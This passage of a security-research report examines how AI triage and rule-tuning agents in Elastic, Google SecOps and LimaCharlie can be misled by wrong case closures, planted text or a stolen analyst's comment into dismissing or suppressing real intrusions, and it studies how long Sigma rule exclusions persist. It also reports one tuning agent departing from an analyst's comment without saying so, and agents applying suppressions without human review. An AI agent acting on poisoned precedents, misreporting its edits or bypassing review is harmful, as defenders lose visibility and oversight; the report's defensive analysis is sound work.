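The error persists as long as the intruder triggers the rule at least once every 30 days and the case is closed the same way each time. Malware that runs daily would trigger it often enough without any planning. By day 45, the agents no longer read the original mistaken closure, only a later case that relied on it. An investigator could still trace the error by following the links between cases, from the day 45 summary to the one from day 20, and from there to the first.

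The quiet period before day 80 removes the precedents about this laptop, but the rule's general history doesn't change because other engineers keep triggering false positives. The agents are therefore in the same position as on day 0, when they got the verdict wrong without any false precedent.

Correcting the record is easier than in Microsoft's system. A true positive enters the history as soon as an analyst closes the case, and no conflict check blocks it. The agents would then have two contradictory closures and be expected to treat both as true, and the part of the prompt that Musquez published has no rule for choosing between them. Changing the closure reason on the old case should remove the contradiction, since the lookup runs again for each alert.

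Reviewing the precedents is harder because there is no list of what these agents currently treat as harmless. To find out, the team would have to read the month's cases or run test alerts through the system.

### How far the safeguards reach

The Pattern Finder has no tools, so planted text can't make it search the logs, send a message or change a setting. Planted text could still distort its report, which then goes to an investigation agent that does have tools. The model that Pandey and Bhujang tested couldn't call tools either, and false claims of authority still misled it. Musquez's argument that the lack of tools ensures injected content can't override the Pattern Finder's behaviour is therefore too strong. The restriction offers even less protection against a manipulated closure.

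The investigation guide is a better defence. Engineers write it for each detection rule, so false closures can't alter it, and the investigation agent must follow its steps first. A guide for the download rule could require someone to ask the manager of the engineer who downloaded the files about any bulk copy of source code, even if similar cases had often been harmless. The published wording ranks the guide above the agent's generic triage steps, but doesn't cover what to do if the guide and the past cases conflict. If a rule has no guide, the agent follows only the generic steps.

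The investigation agent also gathers new evidence, which should expose many bad precedents. For example, if the second download went to an unfamiliar server, the agent would have a clear reason to reject the comparison with the first. New evidence helps less if the intruder's activity looks ordinary in the logs. Most agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to dismiss an attack when their searches found nothing, and a precedent would give an agent another reason to do so.

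The analyst may have information that the agents lack, such as that the engineer is on holiday, but the one-click button makes it easy to skip checking.

### Closures without an analyst

Analysts no longer close every case. Elastic's author page for Maggie Musquez lists a later post, *How Elastic's SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own*. According to its summary, the post reports the AI's accuracy at each confidence level and includes the query so other teams can run it on their own cases. Accuracy at each confidence level is a reasonable basis for choosing which cases to hand over, if it measures more than agreement with analysts.

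Elastic's companion post about cutting triage from 30 minutes to under three describes a longer pipeline from the same team that also closes alerts by itself. The pipeline first runs up to 16 queries to check for known harmless explanations. An Initial Triage agent then closes any alert it judges a false positive with high confidence. The remaining alerts become cases. Specialised agents collect facts about each case, and a Final Review agent can close it, again only as a high-confidence false positive.

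The team forbids the specialised agents from giving verdicts, so that their interpretations don't bias the final decision. Old verdicts can still bias that decision, because all the agents read a background note that includes recent cases involving the same entities, their outcomes, and a flag if one was a false positive for the same alert.

Each automatic closure leaves a reason and a note that analysts can search for later. Alerts that the Initial Triage agent closes never become cases, so they can't appear in the 30-day lookup, but cases that the Final Review agent closes could. Elastic doesn't say whether the lookup excludes those cases. If it doesn't, the Pattern Finder would mistake the agent's verdicts for a person's, because the prompt describes every closure reason as the analyst's choice.

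### The alert analysis workflow in version 9.5

Customers with an Enterprise licence can use a simpler version of this in Elastic Security 9.5. They attach the alert analysis workflow to the detection rules they choose. Elastic's *Alert analysis workflow* explains that, for each alert, the workflow gathers related alerts, details of the rule, how often the rule produces noise, and how similar alerts were closed. A language model then classifies the alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive. The workflow adds a note with the verdict, a confidence score and the reasoning. It can also close false positives automatically if the score meets a minimum, which is 0.85 by default.

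That confidence is the model's own estimate. ALAC calculated its confidence from how often a rule had been right on labelled alerts, but a language model's 0.85 doesn't necessarily mean it is right 85% of the time. A run of similar alerts closed as false positives could easily raise the model's confidence, and Elastic doesn't say whether the workflow excludes its own closures from that history.

Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes automatic closing as off by default, but the documentation lists it as on. A later release turned the workflow off by default in new spaces, which are separate areas a customer can set up for different teams. Elastic doesn't mention the auto-close setting in that release note, so anyone who enables the workflow should check that setting before attaching a rule.

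Elastic has fixed two early bugs in the workflow. The workflow wrote its notes in the default space even when the alert belonged to another one, so the responsible analysts might not have seen them. Its search for related alerts also failed when the original alert was in an older storage index.

A wrong automatic closure can make a larger attack harder to see. Elastic's Attack Discovery feature joins related alerts into an account of the whole attack, and Elastic suggests using the workflow's results to focus the feature on alerts that are still open. If the workflow wrongly closed the source code alert, Attack Discovery may start without that alert. But Attack Discovery also searches the raw logs, so it could still find the download while investigating something else.

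### Elastic's advice on introducing it

Elastic recommends starting with a few detection rules that the team understands well. The workflow should only add notes and tags at first, while the analysts who normally handle those alerts review its verdicts, confidence scores and reasoning. Once the results are reliable, the team can turn on automatic closing for high-confidence false positives, one rule at a time. Elastic also advises teams to monitor whether the workflow has closed real threats more closely than they monitor how much it shortens the queue.

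This order is cautious, and the last piece of advice identifies the right error to measure. But Elastic doesn't explain how to find real threats among alerts that nobody reads. The trial period won't reveal threats that both the analysts and the model miss, because it measures how often they agree, as the 92% figure does.

Random checks like those in ALAC would help, especially if the reviewer couldn't see the AI's verdict or the past closures, but they might take a while to find anything. Suppose the workflow closes 1,000 alerts a month and ten are attacks. If each closed alert has a one in twenty chance of going to a reviewer, the chance that a reviewer gets at least one of the ten attacks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over three months it rises to about 79%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the attack.

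### AlertZero: recording the analyst's decision

Elastic Security 9.6 goes further with AlertZero, a set of agents called Workers that triage alerts, hunt for threats, tune detection rules and do forensic work. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that six Workers were available as a technical preview in Elastic's serverless cloud service and that other deployments were due in early December.

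A Worker can propose closing a false positive and submit its evidence. Depending on the Worker, the customer can choose among three levels of autonomy. In Manual mode, an analyst must approve each action. In Assisted mode, a Worker can investigate detection rules and coverage gaps by itself, but changes still need approval. In Supervised mode, a Worker can take selected actions before an analyst reviews them.

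According to Pogorelec, when an analyst approves an action, it runs with the analyst's privileges and AlertZero records it as the analyst's decision. This makes a person accountable for the closure. But an agent that later reads the record may not be able to tell a case someone investigated for half an hour from one they approved after a glance, and Elastic's Pattern Finder would have to treat both verdicts as correct. A separate field showing that an agent had proposed the closure would keep the analyst accountable and let later agents give that closure less weight.

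## Google SecOps and LimaCharlie: agents that write exclusions into detection rules

An agent like Elastic's, which reads old closures, can misjudge the next alert, but the detection rule still raises that alert. Other agents edit the rule or filter out its alerts. One published runbook (a written procedure) for Google Security Operations (Google SecOps) and similar platforms has an agent read closed cases, find requests for rule changes in the comments, and write the changes for people to review. In March 2026, LimaCharlie, whose customers include companies that monitor other organisations' networks, demonstrated an agent that needed neither the comments nor the review.

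### A demonstration by a Google employee

The runbook, *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, is part of *ADK Runbooks*, a documentation site under the personal GitHub account of Dan Dye, who works at Google. It isn't a feature of Google's product. In *AI Runbooks for Google SecOps*, Dye (2025) introduced an earlier collection on Google's security forum as a showcase, warned that it was not for production use, and wrote that much of the content came from Google's language model Gemini 2.5. The same may be true of the tuning workflow, since its sample configuration specifies that model.

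Four days before Dye's post, another Google employee, David French, shared a video of Gemini tuning rules and called it a proof of concept (*Tuning Rules in Google Security Operations Using Gemini and MCP Servers*, 2025). Neither Dye nor French reports results from a working security team. The tuning workflow includes a sample dashboard with illustrative figures of 15 rules tuned in a week and a 72% reduction in false positives.

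### From a comment to a changed rule

"Detection as code" means keeping each detection rule as a text file in a shared repository that records every change, as programmers do with software. The workflow has six steps:

1. The agent searches the last seven days of closed cases. It looks for cases that have an analyst's comment and that someone closed as normal behaviour, a false positive or authorised activity.
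2. From the comment it extracts the name of the rule, the type of change, and the specific users, machines or values to exclude.
3. It finds the rule's file in the repository.
4. It edits the rule's query.
5. It opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it enters the main copy. The request links to the case and gives the analyst's reason, the edit and its expected effect on false positives.
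6. Automated tests run on the proposal. Once the change is in the main copy, the system tests it again and deploys it.

One comment on one case can start this process. In the 2021 example, Sentinel based its recommendation on two closures and inferred what they had in common. Here the analyst writes the condition, so someone with a stolen analyst account could close one case and request an exclusion that matches their own tools.

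A common defence against agent hijacking is to make the agent ignore instructions in the material it reads. That defence is weaker here because the tuning agent is supposed to follow instructions in comments. The agent could check who wrote a comment, but that wouldn't reveal a stolen account or an analyst's honest mistake.

### The ScreenConnect comment

In the runbook's example, a rule raises an alert whenever someone starts ScreenConnect, TeamViewer or AnyDesk. Technicians use these programs to control computers remotely, but intruders also use them to keep access to a machine they have broken into. An analyst closes a case as a false positive because the user jack.torrance is allowed to run ScreenConnect. The analyst then asks for the rule to "exclude events where hostname != "desktop-7xl2kp3"".

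The symbol `!=` means "is not equal to". Taken literally, the comment asks the rule to ignore every computer except that desktop:

`NOT (host.name != "desktop-7xl2kp3")`

The agent instead added an exclusion for one program, one user and one computer:

`NOT (process.name = "ScreenConnect.exe" AND user.name = "jack.torrance" AND host.name = "desktop-7xl2kp3")`

The analyst probably meant to exclude the desktop. Engineers often do this by adding `hostname != "desktop-7xl2kp3"` to a query, which keeps events from every other machine. Putting the word "exclude" in front of that condition reverses it. The analyst's remark about Jack could also justify a fourth version that ignores ScreenConnect whenever Jack runs it, on any computer.

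If the company has 1,000 employees and 1,000 computers, three programs make three million combinations of program, user and computer that could trigger the rule.

| Version | What the rule ignores | Combinations hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The comment, taken literally | All three programs, for every user, on 999 computers | 2,997,000 |
| What the analyst probably meant | All three programs, for every user, on one computer | 3,000 |
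| Based on the remark about Jack | ScreenConnect, for Jack, on every computer | 1,000 |
| The agent's edit | ScreenConnect, for Jack, on one computer | 1 |

Most of these combinations would never occur, so the practical difference is smaller than the table suggests. But the literal version would still turn the rule off for almost the whole company. If the false positive came from Jack's desktop, as the agent's note on the edit suggests, that version would also fail to suppress it, because the desktop is the only machine the rule would still apply to.

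The agent made a sensible choice, but it departed from the analyst's comment without saying so. In its note, it described the edit only as an exclusion for authorised ScreenConnect use. Another model, or the same model in another run, might follow the comment literally. A reviewer who compared the comment with the edit would notice the difference and could ask the analyst which was right.

Even the agent's narrow exclusion could hide an intruder who was already using ScreenConnect on Jack's desktop under Jack's account. If an analyst mistook those sessions for authorised support work, the exclusion would hide all the later ones. Naming the company's own ScreenConnect server in the condition would help if the log records the server, because an intruder's copy would usually connect to a different one.

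The exclusion has no expiry date. Another example in the runbook is safer because it applies only to programs signed by the IT department on computers in the IT group, and it expires on a set date. A third example excludes development machines in a block of 65,536 addresses, although the runbook's reviewer checklist warns against excluding entire subnets.

*Building Resilient Detection Suppressions*, by an engineer at the data company Snowflake, explains that false positives sometimes come back because the earlier suppression was too specific. Jack's alerts would return as soon as he got a new computer. Someone might then leave another comment asking the agent to drop the computer's name from the condition, which would make the exclusion a thousand times wider in the example above.

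### What the automated tests can catch

The first test checks the rule's syntax. It would catch a missing bracket, but all four versions of the ScreenConnect exclusion are valid and would pass. *Claude Code + Google SecOps for Rule Management* (GromeroSec, 2026) describes a stricter version used in practice. A Google SecOps user uploads the rule, checks whether the platform accepts it, and then deletes it. This catches more technical errors but doesn't show whether the rule ignores the right events.

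The second test runs the rule on sample events, and its value depends on who chose them. A sample of Jack starting ScreenConnect on the desktop would show whether the exclusion works. To catch the literal version, the team would also need a sample from another computer, which should still raise an alert. The runbook lists no samples.

The third test is a backtest, which runs the edited rule on the last 30 days of logs to estimate its effect. Suppose the old rule raised 40 alerts in that time, 12 from Jack's use of ScreenConnect on the desktop and 28 from other computers. The agent's version would remove 12 alerts (30%) and the literal version would remove 28 (70%), so the literal version would look better to a team that only wanted fewer alerts.

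To choose correctly, the team has to know which alerts were real threats, and for past alerts it learns this from the closures. Suppose analysts had confirmed two of the 28 alerts as attacks. The backtest would then show that the literal version loses two true positives and the agent's version loses none, which would probably prevent the worst mistake.

Suppose an intruder was behind three of Jack's 12 sessions, and analysts closed all 12 as authorised. The backtest would show that the agent's version loses no true positives, because the record contains none for Jack. It would count the three attack sessions as false positives removed. The wrong closures that led to the exclusion would also make it look safe.

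Extending the test to 90 days wouldn't correct those labels, but it would make the test more likely to include a real attack. If real attacks trigger the rule about once a year, at random times, the chance that a backtest contains none is e^(−30/365), or about 92%, for 30 days and about 78% for 90 days. A result of "no true positives lost" therefore means little for a rule that rarely catches real attacks, even if every label is correct.

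A backtest also compares the new version of a rule only with the previous one. If an earlier exclusion already hides an attack, neither version raises an alert for it, so the comparison shows no loss. Exclusions can therefore build up without any single test showing a problem.

The runbook's test file also has a fault that would stop the last two tests from working. It should pass the name of the changed rule to the testing tool, but it uses a GitHub field that contains the number of changed files. If the agent edited one file, the tool would look for a rule called "1". Any team that tried the workflow would soon find the fault, but it is another sign that the runbook is a sketch.

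Google Cloud's *Configure alert suppression* describes a similar test for exclusions that people create in Google SecOps. An engineer can check how many detections an exclusion would have removed over the last 30 days. The test is optional and measures only this reduction. The exclusion stays active until someone disables it.

### What the reviewers can catch

Under the runbook, a detection engineer checks the technical work, the head of the security operations centre considers the effect on operations, and a security architect approves high-risk changes. The reviewers' checklist covers blind spots, overly broad conditions, continued detection of real threats, and expiry dates for temporary exclusions.

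This should work well against the literal version of the ScreenConnect exclusion, which any competent engineer would reject on sight. It would be less effective against a narrow exclusion based on a false closure, because none of the three is assigned to ask Jack's manager or the IT department whether Jack really had permission.

The review may not be compulsory. The runbook's deployment file sends whatever reaches the main copy to the live system once the tests pass, with no approval step. To make review compulsory, a team has to set its repository to require an approval and make sure the agent's account can't bypass that setting.

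A companion procedure on the same site, *Detection Rule Validation & Tuning Runbook*, is more likely to find a false closure. It covers 90 days of one rule's alerts by default. The agent retrieves the events behind a sample of false positives and a sample of true positives, looks up the users and machines involved, and searches the logs for attacks the rule might have missed. It then recommends changes and leaves the editing to engineers. The agent still starts by asking why the rule fired "incorrectly", which assumes the closure was right. But anyone who looks at the events behind Jack's sessions might notice an unfamiliar server, which the comment alone would not reveal.

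Managing many rules together saves a lot of repetitive work, but one bad exclusion that passes review could affect dozens of rules or customers. GromeroSec uses an AI coding agent to make the same change to a whole set of rules, and gives adding an exclusion as an example. The agent shows the proposed changes and writes them back only after review. Arctiq, a service provider, built a command that sends one rule to several customers' Google SecOps systems at once.

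### LimaCharlie: the agent decides and applies

Ballmer (2026), in *Agentic AI Security*, describes a LimaCharlie demonstration in which someone asked an AI agent to look at the three noisiest detection rules in a test account. If the agent was highly confident that the alerts were benign, it was to write, apply, and test a false positive rule for each detection rule. The agent ranked the detection rules by number of alerts, investigated the top three, and judged the activity behind them to be harmless. It then wrote three false positive rules, applied them, and confirmed that they worked.

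The agent relied on its own verdicts, not on analysts' closures. An attacker would therefore have needed only to mislead the agent once, and manipulating old closures would not have helped. Ballmer doesn't name the three detection rules, say how many alerts the agent examined, or give the reasons for the agent's confidence.

The number of alerts the agent examines matters because a noisy rule can catch both harmless and malicious activity. Suppose a backup program triggers a rule 2,000 times in a week and an intruder triggers it three times. If the agent reads 50 of the alerts at random, it has only about a 7% chance of seeing any of the intruder's, so it could accurately report that every alert it read was harmless.

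The effect of a suppression depends on how the agent writes it. According to LimaCharlie's *False Positive Rules*, these rules filter alerts after a detection rule has produced them and apply across all of a customer's detection rules. Its examples are broad. One silences a detection completely, one ignores every detection on a particular server, and one ignores any file whose name ends in `this_is_fine.exe`, wherever it is. Like Red Canary's "BlackBear" instruction, the file-name rule would also suppress alerts about malware renamed to match.

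In the backup example, a suppression limited to the backup program would hide 2,000 alerts and leave the intruder's three visible, while one that silenced the whole detection would hide all 2,003. Both would pass a test that checked only whether the backup alerts had stopped.

Ballmer describes no test of whether the three detection rules still caught attacks. LimaCharlie could run one, since it describes another set of agents that run simulated attacks to check that newly written rules fire. *Detection Testing & Validation*, part of a guide to using AI in detection work, argues that teams should let AI write detections unsupervised only if the AI can also run tests that catch its own bad output. The suppression test in the demonstration doesn't meet that standard.

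### Hourly suppression for new customers

A week later, LimaCharlie published a larger version for new customers that have no suppressions yet. *Use Agentic SOC-as-Code to Right-Size Your AI Operations* (Ballmer, 2026) calls it the Baselining SOC. Every hour, an agent goes through all new detections and "aggressively" creates narrow false positive rules. Another agent reports on progress each day and recommends when to move to a normal setup. The suppressions stay in place after the move.

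A new customer may produce hundreds of false positives an hour. LimaCharlie estimates that processing them in bulk costs about $5 an hour when all the detections are false. Its ordinary triage agents cost about $0.10 for each false positive they dismiss, so bulk processing is cheaper above about 50 false positives an hour.

But the first weeks are a risky time to decide what is normal. An organisation may buy monitoring because it suspects an intrusion, or may have one that nobody has noticed. If the agent mistakes an intruder's daily connections for routine activity, its suppression will hide them from the more careful agents that take over later. Ballmer recommends moving on once the number of detections stabilises, but wrong suppressions also lower that number.

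LimaCharlie's suppressions can have an expiry date, but it is optional and easy to lose. LimaCharlie warns that anyone who switches a rule on or off directly through its API must resend all the other settings, or the system resets them to their defaults. An agent that paused a temporary suppression and later turned it back on without resending the expiry date could make the suppression permanent.

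### Speed against review

Ballmer argues for letting the agent act because tuning by hand takes too long. An analyst has to collect the detections, read the rule, find the pattern, write the suppression, apply it and check the result. Ballmer estimates that the agent does in seconds what takes an analyst most of an hour, and it saves more time when a provider has many customers. In MSSP Alert, LimaCharlie's Swearingen complains similarly that other vendors' assistants suggest actions but leave a person "clicking buttons".

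Most of that saving remains even if people review the changes. The agent in the Google SecOps runbook also reads the cases, writes the exclusion and prepares the tests, so people only have to approve the result. But a provider that tunes three rules for each of 100 customers has 300 changes to approve. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours, and five minutes is hardly enough to find out whether a closure was right.

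The case for reviewing a suppression before it goes live is that it can cause harm long afterward. Waiting a day for approval leaves analysts with one more day of false positives, while a wrong suppression with no expiry date may hide an intruder for months. *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, from the same guide to AI in detection work, uses the term "tuning to silence" for a common result in which a team reduces false positives by narrowing a rule until it hardly ever fires.

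*Modular Security Expertise* (mluwork and Dye, 2026) recommends separating duties among AI agents as a human team would. For example, an agent doing basic triage might only be able to view data in Google SecOps. On this principle, an agent that reads comments and log text from many sources shouldn't also have permission to change live rules.

LimaCharlie's other material is more cautious than the March demonstration. MCP Market's *Detection Tuner* describes a LimaCharlie skill, a set of instructions that has an agent test each suppression on past data and requires a person's explicit approval. The version listed as *detection-tuner* by refractionPOINT, the name LimaCharlie uses to publish its code, also has the agent explain what each suppression will hide and why. LimaCharlie also sells Viberails, which can let an agent draft rules but prevent it from deploying them without review. In April,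 *Composable AI Agents and the SOC That Runs Itself* (Ballmer, 2026) described people as reviewing the agents' output and staying in control "at every step". In the March demonstration, the agent applied the rules on a person's order, and the person could inspect them afterwards.

For now, Google keeps a person in the process for its official product. The Detection Engineering Agent has been in public preview since 18 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Google SecOps* (2026). It looks for attacks that a customer's rules would miss and drafts new rules to catch them, which is the opposite of suppression. In April, *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Google's Jon Ramsey as saying that the agent would add those rules itself and reduce one to three days of work to 30 minutes. Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* now tells customers that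 the agent only drafts rules, and that they must review each one and add it by hand.

Suppressions arguably need human approval more than new detections do, because a mistaken suppression removes alerts from the queue instead of flooding it, which makes the mistake harder to notice. A team that can't wait for approval could let the agent apply a suppression for 24 hours, the default for Sentinel's automation rules, and require a person to approve anything longer.

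## How long exclusions last: evidence from detection rule repositories

Companies rarely let outsiders see their detection rules, so it is hard to know how often they remove exclusions that have no expiry date. The best evidence comes from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that security teams and vendors convert for their own SIEMs. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of edits to Sigma in *The Exclusion Ratchet*. Maintainers added exclusions about five times as often as they removed them, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

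### Counting what a rule ignores

A Sigma rule is a text file with a selection that describes the events to look for and filters that list the exceptions. The rule checks one log record at a time, so its text alone determines which records it ignores. Researchers can therefore measure changes in exclusions without seeing anyone's logs.

Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, had already assembled the histories of 4,204 Sigma rules from December 2016 to April 2026. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of 2,355 of them at least once, making 8,234 such changes in total. For each change, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared the rule before and after, and recorded an added exclusion if both of these were true:

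1. The number of conditions in the filters rose, or it stayed the same while the number of values listed in those conditions rose.
2. The number of conditions in the selection did not rise.

The test for a removed exclusion is the reverse. The second requirement leaves out cases where a maintainer extended a rule to a new kind of event and added a filter to make the extension usable.

About 31% of the added exclusions were new values in an existing list. Counting the listed values caught these, but a comparison of the rules' structure would have missed them. For example, one rule watches for programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, because intruders steal passwords from it. In November 2021, a maintainer added a fourth program to the list of three that the rule ignored, which left the number of conditions unchanged.

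| Effect on the rule's exclusions | Changes |
| --- | --- |
| Added | 1,642 |
| Removed | 304 |
| Rewritten, with no net change | 354 |
| Added to support wider coverage | 73 |
| None | 5,861 |

For each exclusion removed, 5.4 were added. The imbalance is larger when counted by rule. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider, a ratio of 13 to 1.

Most rules never gained an exclusion. All 1,642 additions were to 524 rules, or 22% of those whose logic changed. The typical rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion, so the additions were not just early adjustments to new rules.

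Dhananjeyan and Kumaran call the 5.4 ratio a floor, partly because the test miscounts some edits as removals. If a maintainer replaces two program names with a whole folder, for example, the counts fall even though the rule now ignores more. But the test also counts some additions that aren't real. In a sample that one author checked by hand, 48 of the 58 additions that could be judged were real. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also estimate that the test finds about 91% of real additions. Correcting for both errors gives about 1,490 additions, or 4.9 for each recorded removal. The check did not establish how many recorded removals were real, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 5.4, but the errors would have to be much larger for additions and removals to balance.

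### Following each exclusion

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured how long exclusions lasted, from when a maintainer added one to the first later change that brought the numbers of both filter conditions and listed values back to their earlier levels or below. They could track 1,584 exclusions this way. By April 2026, 203 had ended and 1,381 were still in force.

Averaging the lifetimes of the 203 exclusions that ended would be misleading, because it would leave out those that lasted. Also, an exclusion added in 2025 hasn't had time to last three years. Kaplan–Meier estimation, a standard method, handles both problems. At each age when an exclusion ended, the method calculates what share of the exclusions still under observation survived past that age, and it multiplies these shares together.

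Suppose 100 exclusions reach the age of one month and maintainers remove two, so 98% survive. At six months, only 50 of the remaining 98 are old enough to follow, and maintainers remove one of those. The estimated share that survives past six months is 0.98 × 49/50, or about 96%. The newer exclusions drop out of the calculation without counting as removed.

| Time since someone added the exclusion | Estimated share still in force |
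| --- | --- |
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

About half of the exclusions that maintainers removed were gone within six months, and three quarters within a year. Maintainers removed almost none that were more than roughly two years old.

Long and Evans had reported a much shorter time for Sigma. When a maintainer changed a rule's structure and the next edit restored it, the median delay between the two edits was 114.5 hours, just under five days. That figure covers only edits that someone reversed, so it doesn't measure how many exclusions nobody revisited.

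According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 86.7% is a lower bound because the clock also stops if a maintainer removes a different exclusion from the same rule. But the method can also miss removals. Suppose a rule has two exclusions and a maintainer adds a third, which starts the clock for that exclusion. Others then add two more. If someone later removes the third, the clock keeps running because the rule still has four exclusions, more than the original two.

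This could matter for the 86 rules that gained exclusions at least five times. As a rough check, if each of the 304 recorded removals had ended a different one of the 1,584 exclusions, about 81% would still have been in force at the end of the study. A single edit can remove several exclusions, so 81% isn't a strict lower limit, but the general finding doesn't depend on the exact method.

### A placeholder that became permanent

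*Suspicious Volume Shadow Copy VSS_PS.dll Load* (Neis, 2021) is a Sigma rule that raises an alert when an unusual program loads a component of the Windows feature that keeps backup copies of files. Backup software does this routinely, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's files.

For the first 15 months, every exclusion in the rule named a particular program. On 31 October 2022, a maintainer excluded everything in the two "Program Files" folders, where Windows software is normally installed. In a comment beside the exclusion, users are asked to replace the folders with the exact applications they know need this component. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found the exclusion unchanged three and a half years later.

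An intruder normally needs administrator rights to put a program in those folders. But an intruder with those rights could run any program from there without triggering this rule, and ransomware gangs often have them by the time they start encrypting.

The rule has had 27 exclusions, and 24 were still in force in April 2026. Maintainers had only changed how the other three were written, for instance by adding a backslash before a program's name.

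ManageEngine, a software company, publishes a version of Neis's rule for its security product. This version keeps the "Program Files" exclusion, but ManageEngine's page omits the comment that users should narrow it. The version also excludes `vssadmin.exe` in the Windows folder, a built-in tool that ransomware often uses to delete backup copies. The Sigma text, last modified in March 2024, doesn't have this second exclusion, and ManageEngine doesn't explain where it came from. A study of Sigma alone could therefore miss exclusions like this in products that use its rules.

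### How easily an attacker could use the exclusions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also classified the 5,336 file paths and names that these exclusions list. They concluded that someone with an ordinary user account could satisfy 64.1% of them, often just by giving a program the right name. Another 33.0% would require permission to write to a protected folder. They recommend that reviewers start with the 12.3% that are both easy to satisfy and broad.

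The 64.1% is probably too high, because the analysis treats each value separately. For example, Neis's rule excludes `\svchost.exe`, which looks like a name any program could use, but the same filter also requires the program to be inside the Windows folder. The paper doesn't report how common such combinations are.

### Rules can widen while their exclusions remain

Long and Evans used GPT-5, a language model, to infer the purpose of each change to Sigma's rules. It classed 41.3% of the changes as attempts to detect more and 30.2% as attempts to reduce false positives. Many rules alternated between the two. These findings do not show that Sigma's rules are steadily becoming less useful.

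Exclusions could still last a long time, since a maintainer can widen a rule by adding a new sign of attack and leave the old exclusions alone. Long and Evans also studied Splunk's public rules and describe one that detects intruders using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to move between computers. In 2024, maintainers excluded commands connected with a software deployment program. They rewrote most of the rule in 2026 but kept that exclusion. The exclusion appears to check only the text of the command. If so, it would also hide an intruder's command that mentioned the program's folder.

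### Why a wrong exclusion can outlast a wrong verdict

If an analyst closes an attack as harmless but adds no exclusion, the next alert gives someone else a chance to notice the mistake. Suppose an intruder's program triggers a rule once a week, and each analyst who investigates has a 20% chance of recognising it. The chance that the first two analysts both miss it is 64%, but the chance that at least one analyst catches it over the next eight weeks is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. That analyst would close the case as a true positive, which would contradict the earlier verdicts.

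If the team excludes the program after the second closure, it never carries out those eight investigations or reaches the correcting closure. The rule still seems to be working because it raises alerts about other programs. The 83% figure depends on the analysts judging independently, so it would be lower if staged activity misled them all in the same way.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this is why exclusions last. They say the explanation fits their data, but they did not test it. The timing of removals is consistent with it, since removals should be concentrated in the first months if maintainers mostly notice a bad exclusion soon after adding it.

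In Sigma, 71 exclusions applied to rules that were the only ones labelled as detecting some attack technique. If maintainers reviewed exclusions according to the possible harm, they should have removed these sooner. But 89% of them were still in force, compared with 86% of the exclusions on rules whose techniques other rules also covered. If the two groups had the same underlying removal rate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. Because maintainers removed only eight of the 71, the data can't rule out a moderate difference.

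Another possible explanation, and a much less worrying one, is that most exclusions are correct, so nobody has a reason to remove them. If maintainers quickly fixed the obvious mistakes and kept the good exclusions, the survival figures would look the same. In the messages maintainers wrote with their edits, terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" were about ten times as common for added exclusions as for unrelated changes. This suggests that many exclusions were responses to false alarms, but it doesn't show that every report of a false alarm was right, so the messages don't settle which explanation is correct.

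Researchers could test directly whether bad exclusions stay in place because analysts don't see the alerts they block. They would record the events that each exclusion blocks, and show analysts the records for only a randomly chosen half of the exclusions. If analysts then removed far more exclusions from that half than from the other, it would be strong evidence for this explanation.

### What prompts a review

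Other sources support part of the explanation. *Credible Threat Detection?* (Virkud, Wang and Bates, 2026) found that Sigma's maintainers continually adjust rules in response to users' reports of false positives. Users can easily report an unwanted alert, but they can report a missing one only if they learn of the attack some other way.

Elastic (2025) describes a similar process for its own rules. The company automatically flags a rule for tuning when it produces too many alerts within 12 hours, or alerts on too many machines. A rule that has stopped producing alerts because of a bad exclusion would not trigger this check.

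But Elastic also gathers evidence that doesn't depend on customers' alerts. It runs more than 500 malware samples a day against its endpoint protection and investigates any that get through. After tuning a rule, it can also run scripts that imitate attacks to check that the rule still works. These tests could expose a broad exclusion, such as one for an entire folder, but they would be much less likely to expose an exclusion for one customer's computer, because the test attacks run on Elastic's own machines.

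Programmers have a similar problem with tools that check source code for faults. They can suppress a warning by adding a comment to the code. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* that these suppressions also accumulate. Programmers usually removed them within a few months or left them for a long time. No attacker was involved, so neglect or a continuing need for the suppressions can produce this pattern.

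Hu and colleagues also determined what each suppression was hiding and found that 50.8% hid nothing. In 59 of 1,537 histories, a suppression may have later hidden new warnings the programmer never meant to hide. A security team that keeps its logs could make a similar check by running a rule on them without its exclusions and examining the extra matches.

### From public rules to a customer's product

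The 86.7% figure is not a reliable estimate for exclusions in Sentinel or Google SecOps. The Sigma figures cover edits that maintainers accepted into a public repository in response to reports from many organisations, not exclusions that customers add inside their own products. Since August 2024, Sigma has also allowed exclusions in separate files that apply to many rules at once, and the study may have missed these.

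Exclusions inside a company could last for less or more time than those in Sigma. They could be removed sooner because a company knows when it retires a scanner and can then delete the scanner's exclusion, while Sigma's maintainers can't tell when the last user has stopped running a program. They could last longer because Sigma has active maintainers and a public record of every edit, while an exclusion that a company's engineer accepted with one click may have no recorded reason, and the engineer may have left.

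The study also can't show whether any particular exclusion was wrong or whether an attacker caused it, because Dhananjeyan and Kumaran had no data from the organisations where the false alarms occurred. An attacker could try to get an exclusion into Sigma by reporting real malicious activity as a false positive. The maintainers would have to judge the report without seeing the reporter's network, and if they accepted it, the exclusion would reach every organisation that copied the updated rule.

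## Experiments that plant false records in an agent's memory

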